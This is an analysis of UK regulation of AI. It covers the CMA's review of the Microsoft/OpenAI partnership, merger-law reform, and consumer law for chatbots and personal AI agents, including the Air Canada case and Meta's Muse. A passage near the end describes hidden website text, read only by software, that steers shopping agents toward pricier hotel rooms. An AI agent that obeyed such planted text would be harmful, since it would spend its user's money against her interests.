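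Computing power was the most important factor. The CMA found that Microsoft could put significant pressure on OpenAI as its exclusive supplier. On 21 January 2025 Microsoft announced looser terms. It would have only a right of first refusal on new capacity, so OpenAI would have to offer it the business first but could go elsewhere for whatever Microsoft did not supply. OpenAI could also build capacity with other partners, mainly for research and training, which made possible its $100 billion Stargate data centre project. Microsoft kept its exclusive right to host OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies build on OpenAI's models.

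The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" but could not determine OpenAI's commercial policy, so the CMA had no power to review the partnership. It said it therefore did not have to decide whether the partnership raised competition concerns, and that its decision should not be read as a finding that there were none.

The CMA judged the partnership as it stood in March 2025, after the supply terms had changed. It did not decide whether Microsoft had controlled OpenAI earlier, such as in early 2024. The partnership changed again in October 2025, when OpenAI and Microsoft announced a restructuring that gave Microsoft a stake of about 27% and ended its right of first refusal on computing power.

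The case exposed a weakness in the law. A large firm can gain material influence over a start-up that is too young to attract attention, then increase its investment many times over without triggering a new review. By the time the start-up becomes important, it is too late for the CMA to review the deal unless the investor gains de facto control. The hybrid test of 2025 does not solve this, because it changes only how large a deal must be to qualify for review.

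### Was the CMA too lenient?

Civil society groups wanted a fuller investigation of Microsoft and OpenAI. Their strongest argument concerns the standard of proof. At this stage, the CMA only had to believe it "may be the case" that Microsoft had control and that there was harm to competition. The CMA found that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI and acknowledged that no clear line separates material influence from de facto control, yet it concluded that the evidence did not meet even this low standard.

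The CMA said that OpenAI had acted against Microsoft's interests by obtaining computing power elsewhere, finding new investors and making deals with third parties. This is reasonable evidence that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. Outsiders cannot judge how close the case was because the CMA removed many details from the published decision at the companies' request.

The case also took a long time for one that never reached an in-depth investigation. According to the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), the formal inquiry began on 4 March 2025 and ended the next day. The statutory deadline runs only from the formal start, so it did not apply to the preceding 15 months of work.

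#### Political pressure

Campaigners suspected that politics had shaped the outcome. In January 2025 ministers replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business. Norton Rose Fulbright called the unexpected change a clear message that the CMA needed to do more to encourage growth and investment. Foxglove, which campaigns against the power of large technology firms, complained that the CMA had sat on the case for over a year and then dropped it within weeks of Gurr's arrival.

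The timing is suggestive but inconclusive. Bokkerink's departure became public on 21 January 2025, the same day that Microsoft announced the looser supply terms, so either politics or the new contract could explain a decision six weeks later.

The earlier cases count against the campaigners' explanation. Under Bokkerink, the CMA had already found that three AI partnerships were not mergers and had cleared the Inflection deal. The CMA's executive director for mergers, not its chair, signed the OpenAI decision. But the test has no clear threshold, which leaves officials room for judgement, and they knew what ministers wanted.

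The pressure for growth has continued. The CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, launched a programme in November 2024 to improve "pace, predictability, proportionality and process". One of its targets is to cut the discussions before a formal merger inquiry from an average of 65 working days to 40. In May 2025 the government published a "strategic steer" setting out its priorities for the CMA, which centred on economic growth. Gurr has since become permanent chair, according to Akin's *Q2 2026* (2026).

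Critics now dispute what a growth agenda should mean. Lawson (2026), in *CMA*, quoted a report in which the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, argued that bold enforcement itself promotes growth and called for a new steer. The government replied that it backed the CMA to use all its tools "as robustly as it considers necessary".

#### The companies' case

The companies argued that partnerships help new developers compete. Microsoft said in April 2024 that hiring talent and making small investments in start-ups promote competition and are not the same as a merger. The CMA later rejected this for Inflection, where Microsoft had hired most of the staff. But the broader argument has merit, because OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly have paid for their models without large partners, and both now sell business products that compete with Microsoft's Copilot.

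But a partnership can help a developer and still harm other firms. The CMA feared that Microsoft would keep OpenAI's models from rival cloud providers and software makers. An investment does not require such exclusivity, so a regulator could object to the exclusive terms and leave the rest of the partnership alone. Merger law allows this only if the partnership counts as a merger. Otherwise the CMA has to rely on ordinary competition law or its SMS powers, which it has proposed to use on Microsoft's business software.

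### Reform of the tests

In January 2026 the government proposed to limit the factors the CMA may consider. For material influence and de facto control, the UK government suggested a closed list:

- shareholdings or voting rights, for example of at least 15%, or smaller ones combined with other factors;
- seats on the board or the right to appoint directors;
- special voting rights or vetoes over strategic decisions;
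- access to confidential strategic information;
- commercial, financial or consultancy arrangements.

For the share-of-supply and hybrid tests, the CMA would have to measure shares by value, cost, price, quantity, capacity or number of workers. It could no longer use "some other criterion, of whatever nature", which the law now allows.

These changes would probably make little difference to AI partnerships. A contract for computing power is a commercial arrangement, and a licence that lets one partner block the other's sales is arguably a veto, so the main evidence in the OpenAI case would still count. Microsoft's public offer in November 2023 to hire OpenAI's staff may be an exception, because it gave Microsoft leverage but does not fit neatly under any of the five headings. The proposals also keep the four-month limit, so the CMA would still have been too late to review Microsoft's material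 influence.

The CMA supported both lists in its response, *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation*. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright also expected little practical change, while another firm, Cleary Gottlieb, thought the proposals did not go far enough. The consumer group Which? was more sceptical of the whole package. McDonald wrote on its behalf, in *DBT's consultation on Refining our Competition Regime*, that several proposals lacked supporting evidence.

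A more controversial proposal would change who decides the outcome of in-depth merger investigations. Independent panel members now run these investigations without the CMA's Board. The government wants committees that include Board members to decide instead, with non-executives and outside experts making up at least half of each committee. Norton Rose Fulbright reported concerns that political considerations could then influence decisions, or appear to. The CMA says the change would make decisions more consistent and keep them independent of government. A larger role for the Board is unlikely to reassure campaigners after the dispute over Bokkerink's removal.

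The government announced a Competition Reform Bill to make these changes on 13 May 2026. It does not appear to have introduced the Bill yet, and at the end of October it was still analysing the consultation responses, according to the UK government's *Refining our competition regime* page. The only changes to the merger tests so far are the January 2025 thresholds and the CMA's revised guidance of October 2025. Conventus Law said the guidance made the existing rules somewhat clearer.

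### AI deals since March 2025

The CMA does not appear to have opened a merger case on any AI partnership or mass hiring since the OpenAI decision. It may still have looked at some, because its staff monitor deals without announcing which ones they consider.

Large firms have kept making deals of the kind the CMA examined in 2024. Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal listed three in a letter to the US competition authorities. In June 2025 Meta hired leading staff from the training-data supplier Scale AI and took a significant minority stake in it. In July Google licensed technology from the coding start-up Windsurf and hired its two co-founders and part of its research team. Nvidia later made a similar deal with the chip designer Groq.

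Under the Inflection precedent, the CMA could treat such a hiring as a merger if the new employer took over enough of the start-up's activities. The hybrid test would make the size condition easier to meet than it was in 2024, if the start-up had a link to the UK. The CMA therefore has more scope to review these deals than it had when it promised to step up its merger work.

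## How consumer law applies to AI products

In the update, the CMA took the position that consumer law already applies to businesses that use AI. The law applies in the same way whether a shop's employee or its chatbot misleads a customer about a product.

That is legally correct, but consumer law deals with some of the harms the update lists much better than others.

### The harms the CMA named

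Foundation models sometimes produce false statements, known as hallucinations. Consumer law is well suited to this problem when a business provides the model to its customers, because the ban on misleading practices applies and there is an identifiable firm to hold responsible.

AI also makes deliberate deception cheaper. The CMA mentioned fraud, fake reviews, hidden advertising and subscription traps (contracts that are easy to start and hard to leave). A shop that once paid 20 people for fake reviews can now generate 2,000 in an afternoon. The law bans fake reviews whether a person or an AI writes them, so the problem is enforcement. A regulator that fines registered companies can do little to deter fraudsters who operate anonymously from abroad.

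Personalised prices are harder to judge. An online shop might learn that a customer rarely compares prices, and charge her £60 for shoes that others can buy for £50. She would need to see the price offered to someone else to notice. UK law does not ban charging people different amounts, but the CMA considers the practice harmful if it unfairly targets vulnerable people or has unfair distributive effects. It also pointed out that such pricing is often difficult to detect.

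Finally, people may rely on AI too much or too little. Some will buy goods that an unreliable chatbot has misdescribed, and the CMA warned that this could happen even to people who know its limitations. Others will lose confidence in AI and miss out on useful products. Consumer law can do little for the second group, because a firm doesn't break the law when a customer trusts a good product too little.

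### Who answers for a wrong answer?

Suppose a furniture shop rents a chatbot from a software company, which built it on another developer's model. The chatbot tells a customer that she can return a made-to-measure sofa within 30 days, but the shop's terms don't allow it. The model may have invented the rule, the software company may have failed to connect the chatbot to the shop's terms, or the shop may have uploaded an old version of them. The customer cannot tell which of these happened, and the shop may not be able to either.

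Two of the CMA's six principles, transparency and accountability, address this problem. The CMA uses "transparency" to mean that developers give deployers (the firms that put a model to use) the information they need to meet their responsibilities to consumers, and that deployers then inform users.

Under the accountability principle, each firm answers for the part it controls, so whoever caused the error would be responsible for the sofa. Consumer law is simpler for the customer because she can hold the shop that sold it to account. The shop can try to recover its loss from the software company, but small shops rarely negotiate their software contracts, and the company may have capped its liability. The shop therefore carries the legal risk even though the developer knows far more about how the model fails. The transparency principle would reduce this imbalance if developers chose to follow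 it.

### The Air Canada chatbot

The CMA cites a Canadian case in a footnote to the update as its example of a harmful hallucination. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to another page of the site, which correctly stated that the airline gave no such reductions after travel. Moffatt flew to Toronto and back, and Air Canada refused his claim.

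Moffatt knew only what the chatbot had told him, though he could have followed the link to the real policy. Air Canada knew its policy and controlled both the page and the chatbot. It argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information, which the tribunal interpreted as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, rejected that argument in February 2024. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another. It ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

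The case illustrates a deployer's liability well, but it is a poor guide to how responsibility is divided along the value chain, because the tribunal did not consider whether another company had built the chatbot. Air Canada did not explain how the chatbot worked. Moffatt used it before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may not have run on a foundation model.

The ruling does not settle UK law. A British customer could probably get the same result under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which makes a trader's statements about a service part of the contract if the customer takes them into account when deciding to buy.

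### Fines without going to court

Someone in Moffatt's position would normally have to bring the claim themselves, because the CMA typically uses its consumer powers against failures that affect a whole market. Until 2025 those powers were also slow to use, since the CMA had to ask a court to rule that a firm had broken the law.

Since April 2025, the DMCC Act has allowed the CMA to investigate a firm, decide that it has broken consumer law, order it to compensate customers and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, all without first going to court, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explained. The CMA said in its April 2024 update that it was ready to use these powers in AI markets.

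The CMA has used its consumer enforcement powers mostly outside AI. It had opened 20 investigations by October 2026, according to *Direct consumer enforcement* by Cochrane (2026), the CMA's executive director for consumer protection. Eight came from a November 2025 drive against misleading online pricing, and five concern reviews. Between April and October 2026 the CMA settled seven cases, imposed fines of more than £11.8 million and ordered more than £2.3 million in redress.

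Only one of the 20 appears to involve an AI product. In July 2026 the CMA began investigating how Microsoft had told consumers about changes to its Microsoft 365 Personal and Family subscriptions, including the addition of Copilot. This case is separate from the proposal to give Microsoft strategic market status. It concerns what Microsoft told subscribers, not the accuracy of Copilot's output, so the CMA could have brought much the same case if Microsoft had added extra storage instead of Copilot. The CMA has therefore not yet tested its position on false output from AI systems in its own enforcement.

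### The guidance on AI agents

In 2024, the CMA was considering guidance that might cover customer chatbots. It published this guidance on 9 March 2026 as *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). The guidance is not legally binding, according to RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), but it shows what the CMA expects.

Its main rule is that a business answers for an AI agent as it would for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. For the furniture shop, this means that the CMA would hold it responsible for the chatbot's mistake and would expect it to have raised consumer law with the software company before signing up. The CMA also expects a business to:

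- tell customers that they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions, and not exaggerate what the AI can do;
- set up and test the agent so that it respects customers' rights and does not mislead them;
- monitor its work, with regular human checks;
- correct problems quickly, especially if the agent deals with many people or with vulnerable ones.

The CMA gives four examples. An AI agent that runs a marketing campaign must show full prices and make sure influencers label paid endorsements. One that processes refunds must apply both the customer's legal rights and any longer returns period the shop has promised. A customer service agent must answer accurately and must not make it hard for people to use their rights. An agent that finds the cheapest deals must disclose how much of the market it has searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers.

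The CMA is less clear about how much human checking it wants. It tells businesses to keep "a human in the loop", which often means that a person approves each decision, but in its examples it asks only that someone with suitable experience review the agent's work regularly. A retailer with 10,000 refund requests a day would need a large department to approve each one, but only a few people to check samples. The examples are probably the better guide, because approving every refund would remove most of the reason for using an agent.

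All four examples concern a business that uses an agent to deal with its customers. When the CMA published them, regulators were already preparing for agents that work for the customer.

### Working with other regulators

An agent that shops and pays on its user's behalf raises questions for several regulators. Four of them work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the CMA, the data protection regulator (ICO), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the communications regulator (Ofcom).

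In the update, the CMA promised research with the DRCF on how consumers understand and use generative AI. The DRCF was still studying the subject in August 2026, when it described its work on attitudes to generative AI and agents in *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI*. The CMA also promised a joint statement with the ICO on how competition, consumer protection and data protection interact in foundation models. These three aims can conflict. For instance, making a large firm share its data may help smaller developers compete, but some of that data may be personal.

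The third promise was to help firms through the DRCF's AI and Digital Hub, a pilot that gave free, informal advice to innovators whose questions involved more than one regulator. JD Supra reported that it opened in April 2024 and was due to take applications for a year. The DRCF turned some of its advice into case studies, and the CMA refers readers to them in its guidance on AI agents. The DRCF then set up a Thematic Innovation Hub, with agents as its first subject, and invited views from industry, academics and civil society. Firms that took part said data protection rules can be time-consuming to navigate, particularly for small companies.

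In 2026 the regulators turned increasingly to personal agents. According to A&O Shearman's *DRCF paper on the future of agentic AI* (2026), the DRCF distinguishes agents from ordinary generative AI, such as a chatbot that answers questions, by their ability to plan a task and carry it out. On 30 October the four regulators explained how existing law applies to agents in the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). They wrote that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it".

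On 16 November they sent a joint letter to the Chancellor, two other cabinet ministers and the minister for AI. The DRCF (2026) described it as an update on the regulators' work and a statement of what they expect from firms. The regulators complained that some developers had not approached them early or openly enough. KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents* (2026), which drew on two published accounts of the letter, listed its main demands:

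- before launch, firms must meet their legal obligations, check whether they need authorisation and put safeguards in place;
- they must deal with the risks of fraud, unexpected sharing of personal data and misleading recommendations;
- users must stay in control and understand the risks;
- banks, telecoms companies and other partners keep their duties to customers who act through an agent.

According to KBY Technologies, the letter contained no new rules. The regulators addressed it to ministers, but its demands were directed at the companies about to launch AI agents.

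### Meta's Muse

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK eight days later. It had told the CMA of its plans several weeks before the launch, and the two had discussed its terms and conditions. The CMA (2026) asked Meta to reflect consumers' statutory rights in those terms and to comply with consumer law when offering Muse.

On launch day the CMA also published what it expects of suppliers of personal agents. Suppliers must explain the agent's risks and limits when people sign up and, during use, tell them the possible consequences of giving the agent more access to their information or more freedom to act. Users must be able to control the agent easily. The terms must match the marketing and must not contain surprising provisions about who is responsible when something goes wrong.

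Meta changed its terms, and the CMA said the changes made them fairer. The CMA did not say which clauses Meta changed, as Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) pointed out. Without that information, outsiders can't judge how much the CMA achieved, and other developers can't learn from the case. It would be useful to know, for example, whether Meta accepts any liability for a purchase its user did not want.

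The discussions continue, and the CMA is reviewing how Meta presents Muse and how the product works in practice. It says it will act if it has concerns, but it has not approved Muse or found that Meta broke the law. Meta has also given the ICO a voluntary commitment on monitoring, Radar Digital reported. The FCA warned technology companies to check whether their agents provide regulated financial services, and said that calling themselves technology providers does not exempt them, according to The News International's *Meta’s Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026).

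The CMA and ICO advised users to check what an agent can do without asking and what information it can access, and to consider starting with its most limited mode. The advice is sensible, but it relies on people understanding a new kind of product well enough to choose its settings. In 2024 the CMA had acknowledged that there was little research on that kind of understanding.

### Do agents need new rules?

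The CMA thinks existing law is enough for now. It worries that sweeping new rules could be "heavy-handed", according to Bristows' *AI agents are starting to act for consumers*, and believes that agents that comply with current law could put the UK ahead in trusted products. A broad duty to treat customers fairly also saves Parliament from having to rewrite the law for each new technology.

Some businesses want more detail. According to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026), the DRCF acknowledged in April 2026 that agents were developing faster than oversight and making liability and consent less clear. Firms had asked the DRCF for rules that set outcomes and vary with how independently an agent acts. Their request is consistent with the regulators' later statement that existing law applies, because a law can apply to a product without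 making clear what its supplier has to do.

Others think consumer law cannot provide all the answers. Tom Loosemore, who helped set up the UK's Government Digital Service, argued in *Latest Agentic Score* (2026) that the government should publish its own position on agents that use public services for citizens, and not let the norms of online shopping decide the matter. The strongest demand for legislation comes from civil society groups. In Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), they complained to the Prime Minister about the lack of AI regulation based on human rights. They want an AI bill with mandatory obligations at every stage of a system's life. Their letter is more about discrimination, privacy and legal remedies than shopping, but such a bill could put duties directly on the developers that consumer law tends to miss.

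The existing rules look least certain when an AI agent makes purchases. For example, a user might tell an agent to buy a refundable train ticket, and it buys a £90 ticket that she can't return. If the train company displayed its terms correctly, she probably has no claim against it. Her claim against the agent's supplier depends on the supplier's terms and what it told her about mistakes. If those terms exclude all liability, she can argue that they are unfair, but she may have to go to court over £90 to find out whether they are.

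The law on misleading practices is also difficult to apply to AI agents, because it generally depends on how a practice would affect the average consumer. For example, a hotel website could include text that only software reads and that steers agents towards more expensive rooms. The guest would never see this text, so it is unclear how a court would apply a test designed for human readers.

Some businesses already set their own rules for agents. Amazon has blocked shopping agents from its main site, while Walmart lets them in through its own gateway, according to press reports cited by KBY Technologies. Parliament could settle the ticket example with a short rule making suppliers liable for purchases that depart from the user's instructions. Under the CMA's approach, who is liable depends on the supplier's terms and on whether the CMA or a court later finds them fair.
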